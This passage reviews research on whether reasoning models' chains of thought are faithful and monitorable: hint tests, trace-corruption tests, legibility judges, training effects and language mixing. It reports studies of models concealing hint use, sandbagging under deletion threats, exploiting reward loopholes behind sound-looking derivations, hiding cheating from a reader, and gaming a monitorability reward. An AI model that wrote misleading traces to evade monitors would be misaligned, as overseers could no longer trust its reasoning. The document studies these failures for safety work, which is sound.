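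Some scores with similar names measure something else. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a monitorability score from the MonitorBench benchmark. This score includes the same correction for hinted answers that would have occurred anyway, but it has no penalty for false alarms, so a reader who flagged every trace would get a perfect score, compared with 0 on g-mean².

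*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on one set of questions, so those questions couldn't be used to score how well a reader catches misbehavior. The same study found that DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect trace length.

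Researchers also disagree about whether monitorability depends on who or what reads the trace. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju treat it as a property of the model they are testing, whatever the reader's abilities. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, hold that it depends on the reader. When Xiong's team replaced its reader model with another, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98 on medical questions but only 0.62 on code, which suggests that the reader matters considerably in some domains.

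Both reader models also had the advantage of being given the text of the hint and asked whether it had influenced the answer. Someone trying to work out how a model solved a FrontierMath problem isn't told which influences to look for.

### Changing the trace and watching the answer

A tester can change the trace instead of the prompt by cutting it off partway, inserting a mistake, or replacing all of it with three dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) damaged traces and checked whether the answers changed. If the answer stays the same, the original trace probably wasn't contributing to it.

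Zaman and Srivastava applied the three-dot version to traces that had failed the hint test. In many settings more than 20% of them passed, and for one model the share reached 60%. The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. A trace that supports 142 without mentioning the professor may well determine the answer while omitting the reason for it.

More direct evidence of this came from pairing the original question, without the hint, with traces that were written under the professor hint but never mentioned it. The hinted answer became more likely for all three models and on all three datasets. The hint had influenced the answer partly through the text of the traces, although a reader searching them for a mention of the professor would have found none.

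An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. If a model can solve the divisibility item without writing anything, it will still answer 130 when three dots replace its working, even if that working was an accurate record of its reasoning. Damaging a trace also doesn't show whether a person can read it; the kettle trace, for example, would pass this test easily.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, developed a version for reasoning models, the draft-to-answer test, which alters only the conclusion of the trace. On the divisibility item, a tester could add a sentence after "142 − 12 = 130" concluding that the correct answer is 129. In a gentler version, GPT-4o mini writes a reasoned argument for the wrong answer. The model then answers either immediately or after writing a further explanation.

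The test produces two scores. Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the altered conclusion. Draft reliance is the share in which the model gives the same answer whether or not it writes a further explanation after the trace, so a low value means the model is still deciding after the trace has ended. In one case, a trace about Tunisia ended in option B. The model QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain itself first, it cited a survey and answered A.

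Xiong, Qi and colleagues tested six open-weight models. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average consistency ranged from 19.54% for QwQ to 46.37% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). On simpler factual questions, it ranged from 13.39% to 81.75%. The two models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, QwQ and Skywork-OR1, had the lowest consistency on both sets.

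QwQ also had the highest draft reliance on GPQA, at 83.83%, but high reliance doesn't by itself show that the model used the trace. A model that ignores the altered conclusion and gives its own answer both times still gets a perfect reliance score.

Low consistency isn't always a fault either. If a trace says "142 − 12 = 130" and then switches to 129 without explanation, a sensible solver should rely on the body of the trace and answer 130. Xiong, Qi and colleagues accept that ignoring a wrong conclusion may make a model more accurate. They penalise it anyway, because they want to know whether someone who monitors or edits the trace can count on the answer to follow the trace.

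### Asking a model to rate the text

The obvious way to measure legibility is to have someone read the trace and grade it, and language models can do this cheaply. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote instructions for a model judge that gives two grades from 0 to 4. One is for legibility, meaning how well the person who asked the question could follow the text, and the other is for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

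The judge can give confused reasoning a high legibility grade if a person can follow it. It can also give an unreadable trace full coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step, so the kettle trace could in principle get 0 for legibility and a high grade for coverage. A trace that mixes languages gets 2 for legibility under the rubric, even if the reader knows them all.

The team checked the judge by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language lowered legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps reduced coverage. They then graded traces from five 2025 reasoning models on hard benchmark problems the models had answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97.33% to 99.94%, and average coverage from 95.27% to 99.38%. Qwen3 235B scored lowest on both.

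These scores show that people could probably follow these models' traces on such problems. But they aren't evidence of faithfulness, as Emmons and colleagues say. A judge would have no reason to mark down the made-to-fit trace on either scale. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their artificial damage may not resemble how real traces go wrong, in which case the scores could be too high.

### Needing to write and tending to write

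Emmons and colleagues used hard problems because on an easy problem, a trace may be an afterthought, unrelated to the real computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish between necessity and propensity to think out loud. A model needs to write down its reasoning to complete some tasks, but on others it merely tends to, and a change in training could remove that habit without reducing its accuracy.

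A model needs to write out long chains of steps because a single pass through the network has limited depth. Korbak and colleagues call this using the text as working memory. They add that people can understand the text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. That is an observation about current models, and a model could in theory give its words private meanings, as in the kettle trace. Even when a model needs to write out steps, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

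Korbak and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't separate cases where a model needs to write out its reasoning from cases where it only tends to. In the hint test, for example, a model can copy a professor's answer with almost no reasoning, so whether the trace mentions the professor depends on the model's propensity to do so, even when the question itself is very hard.

This may explain a result that otherwise seems to contradict the necessity argument. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju scored two small models with g-mean² and found lower scores on harder questions, where the argument implies that traces should be more revealing. They suggest that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may take the hint without clearly writing that it did so. The necessity argument would not apply in that case, because it covers the steps of a long solution and the model has skipped them.

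A benchmark reader should therefore ask whether the model could have answered the item without a trace. Many current models could probably solve the divisibility item without one, so whether they write an honest trace for it depends on their habits. A long research problem gives better grounds for trusting the trace, unless the model remembers the answer or can guess it.

### Faithfulness as a path for information

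Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a definition that doesn't depend on planting a particular cue. They treat each response as a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. In a faithful response, whatever in the prompt matters for the answer reaches it through the trace, along the path P → C → A. In an unfaithful one, some of it takes a shortcut straight from P to A. They set three requirements:

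- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is known, is low.
- **Completeness:** the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the trace violates this.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Korbak and colleagues use "necessity" in a different sense, asking whether the model could have solved the task without any trace.

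Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and measuring how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two requirements, they either block the answer's access to the prompt or the trace inside the network, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each.

They tested these measures on two models, using GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four strong language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure that blocks access to the trace ranked the two models in the opposite order. Two models are a small sample, and the reference ranking itself came from a hint test, so the new measures have not yet been validated on cases that a hint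 test can't reach.

The made-to-fit trace shows a gap in the definition. If the model writes its steps and then answers from memory, changing the trace doesn't change the answer, so the response fails the necessity requirement. But suppose the model recalls 130, writes steps to fit it, and then copies its final answer from the last line. The trace now determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the last line to 129 changes the answer. The response meets all three requirements even though the model never counted the multiples of 7.

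## How faithfulness rises early in training and then levels off

According to a 2026 hint-test study by Xiong and colleagues, two 2025 papers, one by Yanda Chen and colleagues and one by Guan and colleagues, reported that faithfulness rose early in training, then stalled or partly reversed. There is no obvious reason for the early gain, because outcome RL rewards right answers and ignores the trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore call it a "free gift", and they tried to find out which kinds of training produce it.

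### Two small models over 800 steps

Xiong and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both already wrote long reasoning traces, so the results concern how further outcome-based RL affects models that already reason, not how a base model learns to reason. The team trained copies of each model for 800 steps with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Correct answers earned the main reward, and correct formatting earned a bonus weighted one-tenth as much.

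Some copies trained on only one kind of problem, either maths, code, science or instruction following. In instruction following, a program checks whether a response meets the requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. Other copies trained on all four kinds, or on all but instruction following. During training, the team ran hint tests on the copies and had a separate model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) read the traces. The team then computed g-mean², the reader's catch rate multiplied by the share of non-uses it correctly cleared.

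| Training problems | Change in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models and over test questions on science, code, medicine and general facts. Most of the gain came in the first 300 steps, regardless of which problems the models were trained on.

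These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between the two phases. The middle column compares the starting model with the best result from the first 300 steps. The scores are noisy, with only four hinted responses per question, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the starting score even if nothing has changed. The last column measures change from that same best result, so a lucky early score also makes later training look worse. A gain of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence of any change, but gains of 0.15 or 0.17 are harder to explain by noise.

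After training on science alone, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than before on the science hint tests and much worse on the code hint tests. It also did much worse on a sandbagging test. In that test, the prompt threatens to delete a model that shows dangerous knowledge, and the reader checks whether the trace gives the threat as the reason for a wrong answer.

### What instruction-following data adds

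Instruction-following data seemed to help most, but less uniformly than the table suggests. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.603 when trained on this data alone and 0.542 when trained on everything else. The smaller model peaked higher on everything else (0.420) than on instruction following alone (0.388). Both models did better on the full mixture, where Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.633 and the smaller model at 0.500.

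The highest peaks, 0.639 and 0.566, came from training for 600 steps on all the other data and then 600 steps on instruction following. Xiong and colleagues conclude that instruction-following data can boost monitorability late in training. But these copies trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the extra training may account for part of their higher peaks.

None of the scores is very high. The best is what a reader would get by being right about 80% of the time on both counts, and the smaller model's 0.388 isn't far above what coin flipping would score.

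Xiong and colleagues suspect that practice at following instructions makes a model more likely to mention a planted hint because the need to satisfy strict constraints brings its reasoning into line with its output. A simpler possibility is that the model learns to check every requirement in the prompt, and so comes across the sentence about the Stanford professor too. Being good at following instructions doesn't seem to be enough. Among the copies that never trained on this data, those that followed instructions better had no clear advantage in monitorability, and some did worse.

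### Accuracy and difficulty

Accuracy rose in most of the runs, but monitorability did not reliably rise with it. In the smaller model, the two rose together on maths but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. In Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions on maths and together on code.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. The team trained the smaller model for 400 steps on easy, medium or hard maths problems, sorted by success counts that came with the dataset. Easy problems had at least 8 correct answers in 16 attempts, hard ones had between 1 and 8, and the medium set mixed the two. After training, the average g-mean² was 0.39 for easy problems, 0.36 for medium and 0.21 for hard. On the maths tests alone, the model trained on hard problems scored 0.06, far below what coin-flipping would score, most likely because the reader found almost no mentions of the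 hints.

Xiong and colleagues think the reason is that a model seldom gets a hard problem right, so training has little to reinforce. Lucky guesses, which GRPO rewards most heavily on hard problems, may also contribute. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The model was also very small, and problems that are hard for it would be easy for a much stronger one, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the largest models respond to hard training problems.

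Difficulty in testing had a similar effect. Both models scored lower on large logic puzzles than on small ones, and lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. People who want to read traces for evidence usually care most about hard benchmarks, which is where these models revealed least. (Raising the cap on response length during training lowered the scores as well.)

### Why the score can rise while the answer ignores the trace

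Xiong and colleagues offer two mechanisms for the early rise. One is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A model that gives "142" nearly all the probability has low entropy, and one that spreads it over twenty words has high entropy. Outcome RL is known to reduce entropy because it makes successful ways of solving a problem more likely and others less likely. In most of the tests, checkpoints with lower entropy had higher g-mean². On medical questions, the correlation for the smaller model was −0.82. The proposed explanation is that the model settles on a few regular ways of reasoning, which a reader can follow more easily.

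This evidence is not strong. Entropy tends to fall during training while g-mean² tends to rise, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The difficulty experiment is slightly better support because the team changed the training instead of only comparing checkpoints, but they didn't vary entropy itself.

The other mechanism concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier words when it produces the next one. The team divided each response into prompt, trace and answer, and measured how much each part attended to the others. In more monitorable checkpoints, the answer attended less to the trace, and both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt. If traces had become more faithful in the sense of determining the answer, one would expect the answer to attend more to the trace.

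A hint-test score could rise for this reason alone, because the hint is in the prompt. Suppose the prompt for the divisibility item includes a claim that a professor favours 142. Early in training, the model might write, "There are 142 multiples of 7, so the answer is 142." Later, it might write, "The prompt mentions that a professor favours 142. There are 142 multiples of 7, so this fits." The reader flags only the second trace as mentioning the hint, so the score goes up. But the model could have copied 142 from the prompt both times. It has become better at mentioning what is in the prompt, while its answer may depend on the trace no more than it did before.

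Xiong and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of monitorability" and caution that attention is an imperfect sign of what a model uses. The risk is serious for benchmark readers because a remembered answer is not in the prompt.

To check, the team ran the draft-to-answer test, in which they changed the conclusion of a trace and measured whether the final answer changed too. This test adds nothing to the question, so closer attention to the prompt shouldn't raise the score and should, if anything, lower it. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with a higher g-mean² also did better on this test for most question sets. For the smaller model, this held on maths but not reliably on general knowledge.

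That is evidence that something more than prompt-reading improved, at least in Qwen3-4B. But for three of the five question sets, a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the traces that the team altered. On those sets, the test shows that the model came to follow another model's reasoning more closely, which is not quite the same as relying on its own. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that answers attended less to traces, and Xiong and colleagues don't resolve this.

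### Training that brought no gain

Other groups have also measured the link between trace and answer, and several found that outcome RL didn't strengthen it. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that each require facts from more than one document in a set. With plain GRPO, the share of reasoning steps supported by the necessary documents did not rise meaningfully from about 51%, although correct answers on the same benchmark rose from 59.2% to 79.4%. TruthRL, which also penalises wrong answers, did no better on the share of supported steps.

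Gui and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe steps that the right documents support, whether or not those steps helped produce the answer. By this measure, a trace made to fit its answer would be rated fully faithful if it cited the right documents. Their result shows that outcome RL can make a model much more accurate without making its written reasoning better supported.

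In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the link between trace and answer more directly, using models that look at an image, write a trace and then rate the image's quality. The reward depends only on how well the rating agrees with the average human rating. The researchers kept the image but replaced its trace with one the same model had written for a different image. If the rating comes from the trace, it should now match the other image.

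The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the model ranks the images in the same order as people and 0 means there is no relation. The models are two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and RL here means training with a reward for ratings close to the human average.

| Model | Own trace | Swapped trace, compared with the image shown | Swapped trace, compared with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
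| 7B, before RL | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, after RL | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32B, before RL | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, after RL | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before RL, both models followed the swapped trace almost completely, rating the image it described instead of the one they were shown. After RL, the 7B model mostly ignored the wrong trace and rated the image it was shown. With another reward, which depends on ranking pairs of images correctly, the 7B model's ratings hardly changed when the traces were swapped (0.93 before and 0.92 after). The 32B model still relied considerably on its trace.

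When the untrained 7B model received the trained model's traces for the same images, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. RL had therefore made the traces more useful while making the model less dependent on them, so a test of the traces' content would show improvement even as a test of how much the answer depends on the trace would show a decline.

Rating a photograph is an unusual reasoning task because a model can probably do most of it without writing out its reasoning. Replacing the trace with filler made little difference for any of the models, even before RL. Long derivations are different because a model has to write them out. But what happened with the 7B model could also happen on benchmark items that a model has become strong enough to solve without writing.

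Li and colleagues also showed that this kind of reward easily teaches a shortcut. They added a neutral sentence to the prompt, repeating it eight times for most good images and giving it once for most bad ones. The trained model's correlation was 0.89 when the test images followed this pattern and 0.59 when they reversed it, while a control model trained with the repetitions in random order scored about 0.82 in both cases.

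They also cite Bao and colleagues (2025) as finding that post-training weakens the connection between trace and answer, and Renee Jia and Di Mu (2026) as finding that answers follow a corrupted step less after post-training for reasoning. Post-training covers all training after a model has learned to predict text, including imitation of worked examples, so these results can't be attributed to the outcome reward alone.

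### When the reward has a loophole

Traces can also get worse under outcome reward when there is an easier way to earn it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7B Qwen models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. One task was to solve hard maths problems, but any negative number earned the same reward as the right answer. Another was to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, but the checker tested only syntax, so an empty statement passed.

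In both tasks, a reader's ability to tell honest attempts from exploits dropped sharply, even though training neither rewarded nor penalized the trace. The traces looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, but the output then used the loophole. On the divisibility item, for example, the trace would work carefully to 130, and the answer would then be −1. A judge model graded the traces from these two runs 3.97 and 4.00 out of 4 for legibility, but 2.13 and 0.98 for coverage.

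The loopholes were artificial, and in the maths task the system prompt hinted at which one to use, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a model can learn to write a sound derivation next to an answer that didn't come from it, without any reward for looking honest. A reader could notice the mismatch between 130 and −1, but if the loophole were a remembered answer, the derivation and the answer would agree.

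### Paying for supported steps

If outcome-based training doesn't reliably make reasoning faithful, developers can try to train for faithfulness directly. Gui and colleagues changed both the reward and how it is spread over the trace.

This reward discourages guessing. Let x₀ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before training and y₀ the share it answers wrongly. A correct answer earns y₀ and a wrong one earns −x₀. "I don't know" counts as correct if the documents don't contain the answer and earns 0 if they do. Suppose x₀ is 0.59 and y₀ is 0.16. A guess with probability p of being right then earns 0.16p − 0.59(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.59/0.75, or about 79%. Under an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than an unnecessary "I don't know".

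The other change in FaithRL is a verifier that checks each step against the evidence the question requires. Plain GRPO treats all steps in a rollout alike, but FaithRL credits only the supported steps in a successful rollout and penalizes only the unsupported steps in a failed one.

In the four rollouts on the divisibility item, this would remove the +0.58 credit from the stray phrase "Lantern parchment overlap". In the rollout that ended in 52, the correct count of 142 would no longer receive −1.73, but the count of 90 multiples of 11 still would, because that count is true but irrelevant to the solution.

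The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% over training. Accuracy stayed about level with plain GRPO (82.4% against 82.8%, averaged over three benchmarks), and the share of wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 7.3%. Faithfulness also improved on GSM8K, where a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution. Among correctly answered problems, 68.3% of the steps passed, compared with 52.3% for GRPO.

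The method needs a dataset that lists the evidence for each question, and many benchmarks don't include this. As with rubric rewards, a model can also earn credit by writing the expected steps for an answer it already knows. Its traces may then explain the answer better but be weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

### Paying for dependence on the trace

Another approach is to reward a model when its answer can be shown to depend on the reasoning it wrote. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, which had to read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases.

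One experiment gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the decision depended on the trace. A decision counted as dependent if the model decided differently when its trace was cut off partway. The bonus did not increase this dependence, and it did not clearly improve the model's score either. The score, an average over the two kinds of decision with a maximum of 1, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the bonus. Three accuracy-only runs with different random seeds differed from each other by more than the gap between the results for the two rewards.

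Mendi and Bent found a flaw in the measure. Without any trace, this model almost always speaks, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. Cutting a trace short pushes the model towards speaking, so its decision often changes for reasons unrelated to the content of the missing text. When they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. The bonus therefore mostly rewarded dependence on having a trace at all. The same objection applies to any test that damages a trace and counts changed answers without a control such as neutral filler.

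With the control in place, the content of the trace had a modest effect. Probes inside the network gave similar results. Before the model wrote anything, they predicted its eventual decision hardly better than the text of the conversation did. After the trace, they predicted it almost perfectly, although some of that accuracy may come from the trace itself.

GRPO also provided no training signal on the cases that mattered most. If all eight rollouts in a group make the same wrong decision, they all get zero reward, so none is above or below the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. Mendi and Bent think this is why training didn't correct the model's confident mistakes.

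The model's stated reasons for speaking matched the correct category 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after accuracy training and 47.4% with the bonus. Results on the tests of dependence stayed flat, however, and Mendi and Bent warn against taking better explanations as a sign of greater dependence.

### Paying for traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their target is I(O; Z | X), the information that the trace Z gives about the output O beyond what the prompt X already gives. For one rollout, the reward is roughly

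log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log of the average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all traces in the group

divided by the length of the output. GRPO already samples a group of traces for each prompt, so the calculation needs no extra rollouts and no labels.

Suppose three of four traces on the divisibility item lead to 130 and the fourth leads to 52. The model gives 130 with probability 0.9 after each of the first three and with probability 0.1 after the fourth. The average is 0.7, so each of the first three receives a reward of log(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.25. If the model had memorised the answer and gave 130 with probability 0.9 whatever the trace, each would receive log(0.9/0.9) = 0, so the reward favours traces that affect the model's answer.

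But this reward can favour a wrong answer. If the model gives 52 with probability 0.8 after the fourth trace and never after the others, that rollout earns log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, the highest reward in the group, even though the answer is wrong. The reward is also zero if the reasoning in all four traces really leads to 130, just as it is for a memorised answer. In their first study, the team capped this reward and added it to the task reward. The zero probably matters less when the output is a program, since correct programs can differ from one another, unlike correct numerical answers.

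They also prove a limit on how much a trace can help a reader detect some property Y of the output. If X is the prompt and Z is the trace, the gain in accuracy that an ideal reader gets from seeing Z as well as X is at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)). A trace that carries no information about Y beyond what is in the prompt therefore doesn't help any reader detect Y. An informative trace may not help either, because the information may be in a form that the reader can't decode. The kettle trace, with its private words for 142 and 12, would have high mutual information with the output, and so might an explanation that the model wrote to fit its answer.

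In the loophole tasks, adding the reward raised coverage grades, in the Lean task from 0.97 to 2.47, even though training also rewarded the model for convincing a reader that it was honest. Legibility stayed near 4. The team then tried to provoke cheating by telling a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the grading worked. Explicit attempts to game the grading appeared in about 1% of the traces, but the share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% under one prompt and to 26.0% under another. They consider the gaming minor because the reward didn't rise much, but repeating the answer doesn't help a reader see where it came from.

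*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a separate stage that follows other training and has no task reward. This stage concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which output follows from a given trace, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

They mostly tested it on models whose traces they had first made worse. One had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and to hide this in its trace. It cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and a reader caught 1.4% of those cases. After the new stage, the model cheated in 26.6% of its attempts and the reader caught 37.4% of those, with few false alarms.

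Anwar and colleagues point out that such numbers can improve in two ways. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its trace now shows that behavior. In replacement, the model starts to behave differently, which accounted for most of the gain in correct programs here. Replacement is welcome if the aim is an honest model, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the original model got its benchmark score, because the retrained model's traces describe a different way of working.

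The October study also has a more direct measure of whether answers depend on traces. The team cut each trace at successive points, let the model continue from there, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of its final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces had at least one such passage before the extra training, and 45.5% had one afterwards. The 95% intervals, 34.8–49.0% and 38.4–52.5%, overlap heavily. The average trace had also grown from 71 sentences to 115, which gave it more chances to contain such a passage. Even after training aimed at the link between traces and answers, over half of the traces had no such passage.

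## Switching languages in the middle of a trace

In language mixing, a model switches between natural languages partway through a trace. Readers can see this in the text, without the experiments needed to test whether an answer depends on its trace. Most published cases involve English and Chinese. Linguists call it code-switching when bilingual people do it, and many papers on language models use the same term.

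DeepSeek noticed language mixing in R1-Zero and treated it as a fault. Outcome RL doesn't correct it, because a right answer earns the same reward whatever languages the reasoning uses. It is harder to establish whether training makes mixing more common, partly because researchers count it in different ways.

### How researchers count switches

For *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule-based program that finds switches between Chinese and English. It first deletes text that belongs to neither language, such as formulas, digits and Greek letters. It ignores single letters, function names like "sin", and short runs of capitals, which usually name a triangle or a line. It then records a switch wherever Chinese characters follow English words or vice versa.

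Take the mixed-language rollout from the divisibility item:

> 999/7 = 142.7, 所以 142 个. Multiples of 77: 12 个. 142 − 12 = 130.

所以 means "so", and 个 is a word Chinese speakers put after a number when counting things. Without the numbers, the trace has two Chinese words, then "Multiples of", then another Chinese word, so the program counts two switches.

The method in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) would find no language switch in the example above. It splits a trace into lines, identifies each line's language and calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the lines spread over the languages. If half the lines are English, 30% Chinese and 20% French, the entropy is about 1.49 bits, and a trace in one language scores 0. The example is a single line, so it gets one label, or "unknown" if the software's confidence is too low. The method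 works for traces that change language for whole passages but misses a change that lasts a word or two.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, borrow several measures from linguistics. One is based on the share of words outside the trace's main language. Another, the Integration Index, is the share of pairs of neighbouring words that are in different languages. Suppose a trace has 80 English words and 20 Chinese ones. The share outside the main language is 20% whatever their order. If the Chinese words form one block in the middle, 2 of the 99 pairs mix languages and the index is 0.02. If each Chinese word stands alone between English ones, 40 pairs do and the index is 0.40. The second trace would be much more tiring to read.

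### Before and after outcome RL

Li and colleagues compared successive models from two Chinese developers on English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early undergraduate mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the Chinese version. "Instruction tuning" here covers both imitation of good responses and training on human preferences.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
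|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome RL | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome RL | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome RL and other stages | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

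On the English version, none of these models mixed languages on more than 0.6% of the problems.

Li and colleagues interpret the table to mean that a model picks up a little language mixing from its pretraining text. They think instruction tuning then suppresses the mixing, because people write and prefer responses in one language, and outcome RL brings it back much more strongly.

That fits the first column of figures, but part of the rise comes from longer traces, which have more room for a switch. In a check that cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 672 tokens on the Chinese problems and QwQ-32B averaged 3,420. QwQ-32B switched about once every 586 tokens, only slightly more often than the base model, which switched once every 668. QwQ-32B-Preview switched much more often, once every 217 tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that the later QwQ-32B mixed languages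 much less than the preview because its developers added a constraint on language.

The percentages of problems also overstate how mixed the traces are. QwQ-32B switched languages on 29.2% of the problems, but more than 99.5% of its tokens were in Chinese.

These models also differ in ways other than outcome RL, so Li and colleagues call their claim about it preliminary. Their better evidence comes from checkpoints of a single model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that another group had trained further with GRPO. Li and colleagues gave these checkpoints English problems from MATH500.

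| Training step | Responses with mixing | Score, mixed responses | Score, single-language responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Language mixing grew during training, though it dipped at step 600. Up to step 800, mixed-language responses also scored better, so GRPO would have made them more likely. The comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the better scores, since GRPO also reinforces habits that accompany success without causing it.

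The samples also look small, since every percentage in the second column is a multiple of 1/64 and each checkpoint therefore probably contributed only 64 responses. If so, the reversal at step 1,200 rests on nine single-language responses. It's also odd that a quarter of the responses were mixed before this training began, because larger models distilled from R1 never mixed languages on English prompts in the main comparison. The study shows that mixing can become dominant under GRPO in one very small model, but it includes no comparable series of checkpoints for a large one.

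Models can also pick up language mixing by imitation. Wang and colleagues compared models distilled from R1, which learned by imitating its output, with the models they started from. On logic puzzles in six languages, entropy was 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter distilled model and 0.07 for its starting model. The s1 models in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which learned to reason by imitating 1,000 English examples, mix languages differently. Given a problem in Japanese, they reason in English but keep quoting Japanese phrases from the question to work out what they mean. A reader who has the question can follow this fairly easily.

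### Paying for a single language

To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

*DeepSeek-R1* adds this number to the rest of the reward. Suppose that English is the target language and that numbers don't count as words. Of the four rollouts on the divisibility item, the mixed one earns 0.4 because two of its five words are English. The other three earn 1, including the one with the stray phrase "Lantern parchment overlap", because all their words are English.

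| Rollout | Answer reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage before | Advantage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| 2, mixed languages | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.58 | −0.47 |
| 3, stray nonsense | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| 4, clear but wrong | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.73 | −1.41 |

Training now makes the mixed-language rollout less likely even though its answer is right, and it reinforces the nonsense more strongly than before. The reward improves only one aspect of a trace's readability.

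It can also heavily penalize a few stray words. If all 16 rollouts in a group are right and equally well formatted, and one of them contains some Chinese, that one gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the Chinese makes up 1% of the words or 50%, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward gap.

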